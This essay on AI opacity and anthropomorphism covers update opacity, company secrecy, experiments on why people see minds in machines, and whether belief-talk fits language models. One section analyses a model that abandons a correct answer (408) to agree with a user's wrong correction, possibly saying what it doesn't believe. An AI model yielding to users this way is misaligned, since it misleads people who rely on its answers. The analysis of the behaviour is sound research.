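Learned models can be hard to understand because there is so much to inspect. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call this opacity in practice. They add that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, so a full review could be out of date before anyone finished it.

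Understanding the model requires expertise, which the engineer already has, and access to the weights, but even with both, nobody can work through all of them. A computer could check all 40 trillion multiplications, but people would then be like Beisbart's imaginary Susan, who knows that every step has been checked but still can't explain the answer. They need research to produce a much shorter description that keeps whatever matters for their purpose, as temperature does for a glass of water.

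A short description of a network is hard to find for two reasons. First, detailed methods require a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues report that one of them can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with 9 billion weights, and they consider it infeasible for the largest models. Second, any short description leaves something out, and nobody knows how much. To measure what is missing, researchers would need to understand the full network, which is what they wanted the short description for.

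### Systems that change

Even without such a description, the doctor can learn from experience. After a few months with the hospital's network, she may notice that its estimates are too high for elderly patients and adjust for this. Then the company retrains the network on newer records, and the same data that used to produce an estimate of 0.31 now produce 0.18.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls it *update opacity* when experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input. Companies have good reasons to update their models. For instance, if a celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, many more people may ask to be examined for it, and a clinic's patients will no longer resemble those in the training records. But a newer version can be better on average and still worse for particular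 patients.

Hatherley describes a measure from Bansal and colleagues called the compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version of a network got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 85, but the new one is right in only 70 of the original 80. Its score is 70/80, or 0.875. Accuracy has gone up, but the new version makes ten errors in cases where a doctor had good reason to rely on the network. Bansal and colleagues found that updates could sharply reduce how well people and models performed together, though performance recovered as people got used to the new version.

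Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) write in *Update Opacity* that the user may lack the relevant information because nobody recorded it, because she can't get to it in time, or because it is too technical or too detailed for her to use. They also count changes outside the network. If the hospital raised its alarm threshold from 0.30 to 0.35, a patient with a score of 0.31 would no longer trigger a warning, even though no weight had changed.

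If providers announced every change, doctors would soon stop reading the announcements. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that providers tell each group of users only about changes large enough to affect how those users should rely on the system. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle which changes these are. It requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, but many smaller, permitted updates can also alter how a doctor should interpret an estimate.

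Hatherley argues that objecting to update opacity does not hold machines to a double standard. People also change their minds, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why, but a human expert can answer questions about the change. This argument works for the hospital's network, which outputs only a number, but it is weaker for a language model, which will readily answer such questions. The model's answer may not match what changed, however.

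Access to both versions of the model would remove much of the update opacity. If the company kept the old version and let the hospital run both on the same patients, the doctors could see where the two differ and by how much. This would take storage space and a contract, but no new science. Finding out why they differ is harder, because it means comparing two rules that nobody can yet interpret.

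### What companies withhold

Companies also withhold much of what they know about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 the year before, but the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the criteria and the set of companies changed. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

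Developers can release a model openly and still keep information about it secret. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all had open flagship models, yet their average score was only 30. Anyone could download the weights without learning much about the training data.

We can separate secrecy from ignorance by asking whether the company's own engineers could answer a question about the hospital's network. A law or a contract could make them say when they last updated it, but not which signs led to its output of 0.31, because they don't know.

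Some questions about a model are unanswered only because nobody has run the test. The engineers may not know whether night-time blood tests affect the estimates, but they could find out quickly by scrambling the test times in old records. If they call the network a black box instead, they are presenting a test they haven't run as a limit of the technology. Outsiders often can't tell whether developers are withholding an answer, haven't looked for it, or can't find it. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests used to evaluate its models, which could mean that the companies are hiding the overlap or that they never measured it.

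Secrecy also slows other research. Shi and colleagues note that several prominent results about the insides of language models, including the figure of a quarter of prompts, are hard for others to repeat because they come from companies' own reports on models that outsiders cannot examine.

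## Why opacity invites people to infer mental states

Users of a large learned model usually can't find out how it reached an answer, but they still need some idea of what it will do next. They can get one by treating the model as something that believes and wants things. Philosophers and psychologists have suggested that people are more likely to do this when they have no better way to predict a system.

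### Three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting a system, which he called stances. Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that drives away from its owner when it rings, illustrates all three. From the *physical stance*, an engineer would use the battery charge, the motor and the friction of the carpet to work out how far the clock will roll. From the *design stance*, the owner assumes the clock works as its makers intended, so she expects it to ring at seven and drive off, even if she knows nothing about the motor. From the *intentional stance*, she treats the clock as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. She reasons that it wants her out of bed and knows how far she can reach, so it will head for the far side of the room.

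*Seeing Minds in Others* (Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese, 2016) explains that people normally choose a stance to suit their beliefs about a system. They use the physical stance for a falling ball, the design stance for a machine and the intentional stance for a person. But the paper also cites evidence that people explain a machine's behaviour by its intentions when they are very uncertain about it and have no better explanation, for instance because they know little about computers.

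This might happen with a language model because the other stances are less practical. The physical stance would mean following trillions of multiplications. The design stance works well enough for the hospital's network, which only estimates a risk, but knowing that a language model predicts the next word is not enough for a user to predict whether it will apologise if she says its answer is wrong. If she assumes that it wants to please her, she can make a prediction at once, and often a good one.

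The same reasoning explains why hardly anyone sees a mind in a pocket calculator. People can take the design stance and predict what it will do from its purpose. The hypothesis therefore applies when a system is opaque and its behavior can't be predicted from the system's purpose alone.

Taking the intentional stance doesn't commit anyone to believing that the system has a mind. A chess player may say that the program "wants" her queen only because this is the quickest way to anticipate its moves. Experiments mostly ask people how far something has intentions or a mind of its own, and a person might agree in either sense. (Whether such descriptions of a model are ever correct is a separate question.)

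### Knowledge, company and control

The psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a theory of why people anthropomorphise some things more than others. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) summarised the theory's three factors and tested one of them.

One factor is that people know a great deal about themselves and other humans, and they draw on this knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar. Young children, for example, reason about animals as if they were people until they learn more about animals. Another factor is the desire for company. Lonely people are more likely to see pets and gadgets as humanlike, and people whom researchers had made to feel lonely described their pets in more human terms. The last factor is effectance motivation, the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. Someone who badly wants to know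 what a machine will do may use her model of people, because it is the richest model of behaviour she has.

Opacity could lead people to infer mental states in two ways. A person who doesn't know how a machine works has little besides her knowledge of people to draw on, and she may also feel a stronger need to make sense of the machine. Waytz and colleagues open with a passage from David Hume that combines the two ideas. Hume thought that humans live in "such an absolute ignorance of causes" and worry so much about their future that they attribute thought and passion to unknown causes. Loneliness has nothing to do with opacity, so a lonely user might see a mind in a chatbot that she understands quite well.

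The theory treats human concepts as a starting point, which people then correct with further thought. But *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that some evidence suggests the opposite order. In experiments by Levin and co-workers, an agent chose one of two objects, the objects swapped places, and participants predicted what the agent would choose next. An agent that wants a particular object should follow it to its new place. Participants expected this of a human much more than of a robot or a desktop computer, and giving the robot a human shape made no difference. They expected it more of the robot only after closely watching it make a series of choices. In similar scenarios, people who answered quickly distinguished more sharply between humans and machines than people who took longer. These results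 suggest that people often start with the design stance toward a machine and attribute a mind to it later, as we would expect if the intentional stance is a fallback.

### Faulty computers and unpredictable gadgets

Waytz and colleagues ran six studies on effectance motivation. They began by asking 49 students how often their computers gave trouble and how much the computers seemed to "have a mind of their own". The two ratings correlated at .52. Another 63 students rated whether their computers behaved as if they had beliefs and desires, and these ratings correlated with faults at .34. Judging by the squared correlations, the two ratings shared about 27% of their variation in the first group and 12% in the second.

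The researchers acknowledge that something else could explain the link, such as annoyance at the faults or a student's expertise. Expertise is the more relevant to opacity, because a student who knows little about computers may both run into more faults and find computers more mysterious. Her ignorance, rather than the faults, would then explain why she sees a mind in the computer.

To test cause and effect, the researchers had 32 people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky. Half the participants read a predictable description of Clocky, in which the owner could program it either to run away or to jump on top of her when she pressed snooze. The other half read an unpredictable description, in which Clocky would do one or the other. The other gadgets' descriptions were varied in the same way, so differences between the gadgets can't explain the result. Participants then rated how far each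 gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, with instructions to take the questions literally. On a scale from 1 to 7, the unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69.

Participants also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so greater liking doesn't explain why they saw more mind in them. But the descriptions varied control as well as predictability. A gadget that the owner can program is easier to predict and to control, and participants rated their control at 5.11 for the predictable gadgets and 2.85 for the unpredictable ones.

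Unpredictable behaviour might also simply remind people of humans. The researchers asked 39 other people about this, and 24 said that predictable movement was more typical of a human. But when asked which kind of device would remind people most of a human, 17 chose an unpredictable one and 15 a predictable one. These answers seem to make this explanation less likely, but they don't rule it out.

A third study repeated the gadget task with 23 people in a brain scanner. They rated only whether each gadget had a mind of its own, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave 2.73 to the unpredictable gadgets and 1.58 to the predictable ones. The unpredictable gadgets also produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is active when people think about other people's minds. The researchers take this as a sign that participants meant more than a figure of speech.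 They acknowledge that the region also helps process rewards and prediction errors, but point out that its activity was linked to that of other regions involved in thinking about minds. The scans are suggestive, but they can't show what participants believed about the gadgets.

### A random robot and paid predictions

In the fourth study, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum used a computer to ask a robot called Asimo ten yes/no questions of their own. The software picked the answers at random. One group got five yeses and five noes, another got eight yeses and two noes, and the third got two yeses and eight noes. The group with evenly split answers gave Asimo the highest ratings of mind, although its ratings did not differ reliably from the mostly-yes group's in a direct comparison.

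The fifth study varied how motivated people were to predict a robot's behaviour. All 63 participants watched the same six videos, each of which stopped before the robot finished what it was doing. In one, a person hit the robot, and a caption said that it would either strike back or retract. Some participants earned a dollar for each correct prediction, while the others only read the captions. The paid group saw more mind in the robot. This is the best evidence in the series that wanting to predict something is enough to make people see more mind in it. However, the paid group also rated the robot slightly higher on unrelated qualities such as efficiency, and the researchers found no clear sign that payment raised the ratings of mind more than the others.

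| What participants judged | People | Scale | Average rating of mind | Distance up the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions of gadgets | 32 | 1–7 | unpredictable 2.02, predictable 1.69 | 17%, 12% |
| The gadgets, in a scanner | 23 | 1–5 | unpredictable 2.73, predictable 1.58 | 43%, 15% |
| A robot that answered questions | 55 | 1–5 | even split 1.87, mostly yes 1.57, mostly no 1.26 | 22%, 14%, 7% |
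| Videos of a robot | 63 | 1–7 | paid 2.20, unpaid 1.65 | 20%, 11% |

All these averages are in the lower half of the scale, and on the longer questionnaires they are in the lowest quarter. Only the scanner study's average is near the middle, and that study asked about "a mind of its own", a phrase people also use for ordinary objects that are hard to control. Unpredictability and payment moved the typical participant from "hardly at all" to "a little". Averages can hide a minority who see much more, and the paid group's ratings were more spread out than the unpaid group's, but nothing here suggests that most people concluded that a gadget or a robot had a mind.

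The last study tested whether thinking of something in human terms makes it seem easier to understand. Forty-two people watched short videos of a puppy, a sociable robot, Clocky and moving shapes. Each person described two of them in human terms and two as a detached observer would. People felt slightly better able to understand and predict the things they had described in human terms, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers did not check whether anyone's predictions actually improved. Some of the difference may also come from the detached descriptions, since describing a puppy without mentioning what it wants is unusual and could make the puppy seem more puzzling than usual.

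### Unpredictability or ignorance?

In these experiments, the researchers varied how predictable a thing was, or how much people wanted to predict it, but not what participants knew about how it worked. Neither description of Clocky explained its motor or software, and the museum visitors knew equally little about Asimo in all three groups. A process can be unpredictable without being opaque, as the Game of Life shows.

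The Asimo study includes some direct evidence that understanding a robot differs from being able to predict it. The three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot's "thought process", and these ratings had almost no correlation with how predictable they found it (r = .038). Waytz and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken the question to be about the robot's programming, or that understanding and predictability are different things. If either suggestion is right, the group that saw the most mind in Asimo found it the least predictable but didn't feel they understood it any less than the other groups did.

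Studies have not always found that unpredictability leads people to see more mind in a machine. In *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019) had 53 people move their heads either in time with a small robot or deliberately out of time with it. If unpredictability makes a robot seem more like an independent agent, people should see more mind in it when the two move out of time. The researchers found no significant difference on two questionnaires about the robot's mind.

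This is weaker counter-evidence than it looks. In about half the pairs the robot led, and its movements were random whether or not the participant copied them, so its predictability hardly changed. The proper test is the group of 27 participants who led, because the robot copied them in one session and moved at random in the other. On a questionnaire scored from 5 to 35, they gave the random robot 8.81 and the copying robot 8.07, a small difference in the expected direction, with both scores again very near the bottom of the scale. In the full sample, the data were only about twice as likely under a model without an effect of synchrony as under a model with one, so the study does little to settle the question.

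Baker and colleagues measured mental conflict, a state similar to bafflement. In their first experiment, 122 people watched a 34-second video in which a woman finds a door locked, looks for her keys and then sees a small robot holding them. Participants who reported more conflict, such as worry that their answers were inconsistent, attributed more mind to the robot. A second experiment with 115 people found the same link for conflict felt during the session but not for conflict felt over the previous days and weeks, so the result doesn't just reflect people who are generally unsure of themselves.

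But the researchers could not reliably produce this conflict. They asked participants to write arguments for or against a belief, and the side they argued had no clear effect on how conflicted they felt, so the evidence is only correlational. In an earlier experiment the researchers describe, people worked with a very limited robot in a simulated hazardous-materials emergency, and those who felt more conflict attributed fewer intentions to computers. Confusion may lead people to see more mind in a machine that does better than they expected and less in one that disappoints them.

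### Explaining how a language model works

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, did teach some of their participants how a system works. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes and reflected one of Dennett's stances:

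- The *machine* video explained how a model produces text through next-word prediction.
- The *tool* video described what people use language models for and gave tips on writing requests.
- The *companion* video presented models as social beings and compared talking to one to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The average rating was 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 across the other three groups. The difference came from cognitive capacities such as remembering things (5.00 against 4.47) and from emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings of bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, were close to 1 in every group. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers drew some conclusions of their own.

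People who had just learned from the machine video how a model produces text attributed about as much mind to it as people who had watched no video. Watching any of the videos made participants more confident in their ratings, though the video groups' combined ratings hardly differed from those of the group without a video.

This result counts against the simple claim that people see a mind in a language model because they don't know how it works, but there are several reasons not to give it too much weight. The emotional ratings were already so low that they had little room to fall. Many of the cognitive capacities, such as "doing computations", are ones an engineer might well attribute to a machine. The script of the machine video also used mental language. It said that a mechanism called attention helps the model "pay attention" to clues, and it invited viewers to notice themselves doing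 something similar.

The video also removed only part of the opacity. It described the general procedure but not what any model has learned, which could not be covered in five minutes. A viewer who knows about next-word prediction is hardly better at predicting what a model will say to her. If people adopt the intentional stance because they have no other way to predict a system, the machine video gave them little reason to drop it. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the view that ignorance leads directly to seeing a mind than against the view that people adopt the intentional stance for lack of another way to predict a system.

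The companion video's success is also hard to interpret. Its narrator said outright that models understand people and show empathy, so some viewers may simply have believed the narrator. The video also showed the model as a robot figure, while the machine and tool videos showed it as a box.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect. Average cognitive ratings on these ten capacities had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22 in nine months, while emotional ratings had barely changed. The researchers suggest that people were becoming more familiar with the technology.

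This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach, with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by stating that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. Participants agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its answer was consistent and 62% when it wasn't. The video they had watched made no difference to overall agreement, which was between 74% and 77% in every group. So the companion video changed what people believed about language models without making them more likely to accept a model's answers. In the first study, the companion group reported the least trust in models' outputs, at 4.31 out of 7, and the tool group the most, at 4.77.

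The machine video did have one effect on behaviour. People who had watched it agreed with only 57% of the inconsistent answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant. That is plausible, but inconsistent answers in this experiment were as likely to be correct as consistent ones, so rejecting more of them was not in itself better judgement. It might be a good habit with real models if their contradictions tend to accompany errors. The researchers also measured agreement rather than reliance in the strict sense, because participants did not give their own answers before seeing Theta's.

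### Ten answers instead of one

A chat window normally shows one answer, which hides that the software generates its words partly by chance. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tested whether people would see the model as less humanlike if this randomness were visible. They showed 19 people one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers to the same question, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. The number of answers had no significant effect on how humanlike people found the model or how much they trusted it.

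With 19 participants, only a large effect was likely to show up. Most of them were studying computer science, and they had little tendency to anthropomorphise things in the first place. Their comments are more informative than the averages. One participant, who saw ten conflicting solutions to a logic puzzle, called the output "word salad". Another saw answers to the same puzzle and rated them "very lifelike" because they differed so much. A third, who had asked for advice, said a person asked the same question ten times would also give different answers.

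This intervention could have opposing effects on how readily users attribute mental states to the model. Seeing ten varied answers teaches the user something about how the model works, which should reduce attributions if ignorance causes them. It also makes the model seem less predictable, which should increase attributions if Waytz and colleagues are right. The two effects could cancel out, and a study that changes both the user's knowledge and the model's apparent predictability at once can't detect this, however many people take part.

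Changing how journalists write about models may not do much either. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave some participants a news story that described a language model in human terms and others a story that used computational metaphors. The framing had no effect on the mental capacities that the 529 participants ascribed to models. This seems to conflict with the companion video results, but a metaphor in a news story is a much weaker message than a narrator spending several minutes telling viewers that language models understand them.

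### Humanlike cues

People may see a mind in a language model simply because it talks like a person. If so, a fluent reply would suggest a mind even to someone who knew a lot about the mechanism, and a system that only printed numbers would seldom suggest one, however opaque it was.

Stone provides some indirect evidence that command of language leads people to attribute thinking to ChatGPT. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though below adult humans. For experience, such as feelings, they rated it below everything except robots. Most people know no more about how a robot works than about how ChatGPT works, so ChatGPT's command of language is a more plausible explanation than ignorance for why it ranks so much higher than robots for thinking.

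Appearance also affects whether people infer mental states, at least once it is human enough. Martini and colleagues gradually blended a picture of a mechanical-looking robot into a more humanlike robot, and then that robot into a person. They asked 160 people to rate whether each face looked alive and had a mind, and whether its owner would feel pain, like to spend time with friends and be good to talk to. Ratings stayed flat from the mechanical robot to the humanlike one and rose only when features of the real person began to appear. The participants had no information about how any of the robots worked, so knowledge can't account for the rise. But part of the rise must have occurred because people were increasingly looking at a photograph of a person, who does have a mind.

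People can attribute mental states to things that look nothing like humans. In a 1940s experiment, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and viewers described the shapes as characters with motives, such as a big triangle chasing a small one. Movement was enough to prompt these descriptions, and fluent conversation is a far richer pattern of behavior.

Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, argue that researchers often confuse how humanlike a robot's design is with how much humanity people read into it. They distinguish four cases, based on whether the design is humanlike and whether people attribute human qualities to it. The opacity hypothesis matters most for the case they call emergent anthropomorphism, in which people see human qualities in a machine that nobody designed to look or act human. A chatbot with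 a name and a friendly manner is a poor test of the hypothesis, because we would expect its design to prompt such attributions even without opacity.

They also suggest that people may attribute less to robots as they learn more about how robots work, but they do not test this. Two earlier experiments indicate that the content of the information matters as well as the amount. Heijnen and colleagues describe one in which a robot partner influenced people's responses more when the researchers said its programming was biologically inspired and autonomous than when they called it purely deterministic. Martini and colleagues describe another in which people were more willing to follow a robot's gaze when they believed its eye movements reflected human behaviour rather than a program. An explanation of a language model could therefore lead people to attribute more to the model if it dwells on "neurons",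 "learning" and "attention".

Humanlike cues currently look like a better explanation than ignorance of the mechanism for why people attribute mental states to language models. However, the evidence for this is mostly indirect, and none of these studies varied both the cues and people's knowledge in the same experiment. Both explanations may also be true. For example, knowing the mechanism might not change how people see a machine that prints numbers, but it might weaken the impression a friendly reply makes.

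### How to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate the effects of knowledge, predictability and humanlike language by using a chatbot that follows ten written rules. The rules would fit on a card, so researchers could teach participants everything that matters about how the chatbot works, which nobody can do for a large language model.

One group would study the rules on the card and work out some replies by hand until they could predict what the chatbot would say. A second group would never see the rules but would practise on examples until they could predict its replies equally well. A third group would get neither the rules nor the practice. Half of each group would talk to a version that writes warm, first-person sentences, and the other half would get the same information as bare codes. Everyone would then rate, separately, how much the chatbot thinks and feels, and say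 whether they meant their answers literally.

If ignorance of the mechanism matters in its own right, people who know the rules should attribute less mind to the chatbot than people who only practised, even though both groups predict it equally well. If only predictability matters, these two groups should give similar ratings, both lower than the third group's. If humanlike language is what matters, the warm version should be rated higher than the codes in all three groups. If knowledge only weakens the effect of the language, knowing the rules should lower ratings of the warm version but hardly change ratings of the codes.

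The gadget study found a difference of about 0.3 points, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two separate groups, the experiment would need about 175 people in each, or just over 1,000 for all six combinations. The result would apply most directly to simple chatbots. Nobody knows the rules of a real language model, so an experiment on one couldn't include a group that knows them, but it could still compare people who have practised predicting the model's answers with people who have watched a general explanation.

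## When describing a model in mental terms is justified

People who describe a model in mental terms because they don't know how it works may still be right. A child who has never heard of nerves or hormones can correctly say that the dog wants its dinner. Whether a mental description of a language model is justified depends on which mental state people attribute to the model and what they use the description for.

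### Error, fiction, tool or truth

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) separates the question of whether language models have mental states from the question of whether it is appropriate for users to talk as if they do.

Some writers answer no to both questions. *AI and World Models* (2026) treats users' intentional stance towards language models as a dangerous misconception. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions.

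A more popular argument is that a model "just" predicts the next word, so we can explain it without mentioning a mind. Shevlin replies with the vision scientist David Marr's idea that scientists can describe one system at several levels. A physiologist can explain people's sense of cold by its purpose, by how the body compares signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, or by the nerves involved, and all of these explanations can be true. If a full account of the mechanism ruled out beliefs, it would rule them out in people too. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, add that people who say "just" often don't specify which capacity the models lack. These replies defeat one argument for the error view but not the view itself, which can also rest on theories of what gives a thought its content.

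Others regard mental terms as part of a fiction that users knowingly take part in, and *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) applies this view to chatbots. A user can ask what a chatbot wants in the way a theatregoer asks what Hamlet wants. This works well for describing some odd behaviour. When Anthropic had a model run a vending business in its offices, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Users can treat this as something a fictional shopkeeper said, without supposing that the model believed it owned a blazer.

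Shevlin has two objections to stopping there. First, companies design companion chatbots to wear down the detachment users need to keep treating them as fiction. Second, when an actor improvises, the actor's intentions explain why the character's behaviour makes sense. If nothing in a model corresponds to the actor, it is unclear why treating the model as a character predicts its behaviour so well. A defender could reply that the model combines patterns from human writing. Shevlin finds this plausible for models that have only had pre-training, which drift between voices, but less so for assistants that keep a steady persona, take in new information and work with other agents.

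People who treat mental terms as a predictive tool consider them justified when they predict behaviour well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes this approach, defining a system as having a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief. On this definition, a mental description that predicts well enough is also literally true. Dennett also argued that the intentional stance works because it picks out real patterns.

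Cappelen and Dever (2025) also defend the literal truth of mental descriptions, arguing that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. Shevlin more cautiously suggests that models may have beliefs, desires and intentions "but perhaps little else". Under stricter theories of belief, models would not qualify. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required beliefs to have an internal structure of recombinable parts, and another account requires that evidence against a belief feel unpleasant. Shevlin avoids the dispute by treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence and how widely it influences reasoning.

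### A model that changes a correct answer

By Dennett's pragmatic test, a mental description is justified if it predicts behaviour better than the available alternatives. Suppose a user asks a language model for 17 × 24 and it correctly answers 408. She replies that she's pretty sure the answer is 418, and the model apologises and agrees.

One explanation is that the model now believes the answer is 418. A rational believer would weigh the objection as evidence. If users object to 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a believer who was 95% sure of 408 should still be 76% sure after the objection:

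(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 0.76

A believer who started out only 60% sure should drop to 20%. This explanation therefore predicts that the model will change its answer on questions that are hard for it and keep it on easy ones.

Another explanation is that the model wants to please the user. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), suggest that a stable goal of this kind might produce answers that look unstable, in which case the model would be saying things it doesn't believe. If so, it should give in to users who disagree with it even on easy sums, but not to a user who makes clear that she would rather be corrected.

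A third explanation is that training rewarded agreement. The simplest version is that the model learned a habit of yielding whenever someone objects. The explanations come apart in some situations:

| Situation | Changed its mind | Wants to please | Habit of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| User objects; model was unsure | gives way | gives way | gives way |
| User objects; model was almost certain | stands firm | gives way | gives way |
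| Same, but she asks it to correct her if she's wrong | stands firm | stands firm | gives way |
| User is disappointed but doesn't dispute the answer | stands firm | may soften or change it | stands firm |

These are only predictions, and different models may well behave differently. The original exchange doesn't show whether the model was trying to please the user or acting out of habit, although it is evidence against a rational change of mind if the model was almost certain of 408. A new conversation wouldn't separate the three explanations either, because they all predict that the model will return to 408 when the objection is no longer in its context.

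Each explanation also has a weakness. "It wants to please" works poorly when a model refuses a request and annoys the user. Someone could add a desire to follow rules, but each added desire makes the description save less effort. "Training rewarded agreement" is the only one of the three that predicts what developers would see if they changed the rewards. But it is little help in predicting what this model will do next, because the same rewards could have produced either the habit or something closer to a desire to please. It explains where the behaviour came from, so it can be true alongside either of the others.

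In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o's stated attitude to Vladimir Putin shifted after it wrote an essay for or against him, and shifted more when it had apparently chosen which essay to write. They compare this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to match their opinions to their actions, but they say the model only mimics it. Their critics attribute the shifts to the text already in the conversation. The extra effect of choice is the more informative result, because the essay's presence alone wouldn't predict it. But the apparent choice is also part of the conversation, so a more detailed version of the critics' account might predict it too.

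### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, made the pragmatic test measurable. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the models had to forecast. They asked 16 questions about each case. Three asked in different ways how likely something was, such as kidney disease in this patient, and the other 13 asked for yes/no decisions, such as whether to order a test or take a bet.

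They then assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For the yes/no decisions, the assumption can be written as:

odds of "yes" = *a* × (odds of the hidden number)^*b*

The researchers estimate the constants *a* and *b* for each question, keeping *b* above zero so that more belief always makes "yes" more likely. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 2, a hidden number of 0.2 gives a 20% chance of "yes", one-third gives 50%, and 0.6 gives 90%.

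The researchers inferred the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions also remained accurate on kinds of decisions and whole areas that the researchers had left out when estimating the constants.

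Weaker models were less consistent across wordings. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking when the chance of winning is above one-third, so offering it should produce the same decisions as an instruction to say yes above 33%. Weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability, while the strongest ones showed little of this effect.

These results make "belief" a useful description of capable models in simple yes/no problems, but the test is fairly easy to pass. The hypothetical hospital network would pass easily if the hospital attached 16 different alarms to its one risk estimate, yet few people would say that the network believes anything. But nobody built a single number into the language models, and a model can fail the test, as the weaker ones did. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.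 A sceptic could call the hidden number a risk score and make all the same predictions.

To examine whose belief the number would be, they also had two models reason about a case five separate times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So what "the model" believes depends partly on the weights and partly on the conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also treats model beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to describing models in mental terms. One of their replies is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. That would preserve the description, but a user could no longer apply predictions from one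 conversation to the next.

### What researchers have found inside models

Behaviour can't show whether anything inside a model corresponds to a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein's survey of the internal evidence relies heavily on studies from before 2025, including one by Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model never saw a board or the rules, yet it learned to produce legal moves. In a further test, it did equally well on games whose opening move was absent from its training data, so it hadn't just memorised games. The researchers also trained separate programs, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

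A successful probe shows that a model's internal states contain certain information, but to count as beliefs, those states must also influence its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein cite other studies as evidence that models' outputs do depend on such states. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* proposes a stricter check, in which researchers should list what beliefs, desires and intentions each characteristically do, and apply one of these words to a state only if it plays the matching role and neither of the other two.

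By that standard, the Othello result seems to show part of a belief but no part of a desire. The model tracked the board and continued lists of moves, but nothing suggests that it wanted to win. Some philosophers would also require a model to mark statements internally as true or false before it counts as having beliefs. Some studies report such a marker in language models, but Levinstein and a co-author have argued that the studies are flawed. So there is good evidence that models represent features of the world, but much weaker evidence that these representations do everything beliefs do.

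### Goals and feelings

Attributing goals to a system requires separate evidence, because a system can represent the world without trying to change it. The best evidence comes from agents that write software. They break a task into steps, run tests and revise the plan when something fails, and it's hard to predict their next move without mentioning what they are trying to do. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider it an open question whether these agents have goals, because the user sets the goal, an agent typically starts each session with no memory of the last, and its behaviour may reflect a mix of influences from training and instructions with no clear ranking. The first objection seems the weakest, since an employee who adopts her manager's goal still has that goal. The third is more serious, because a desire is useful for prediction only if people know when it will override the others.

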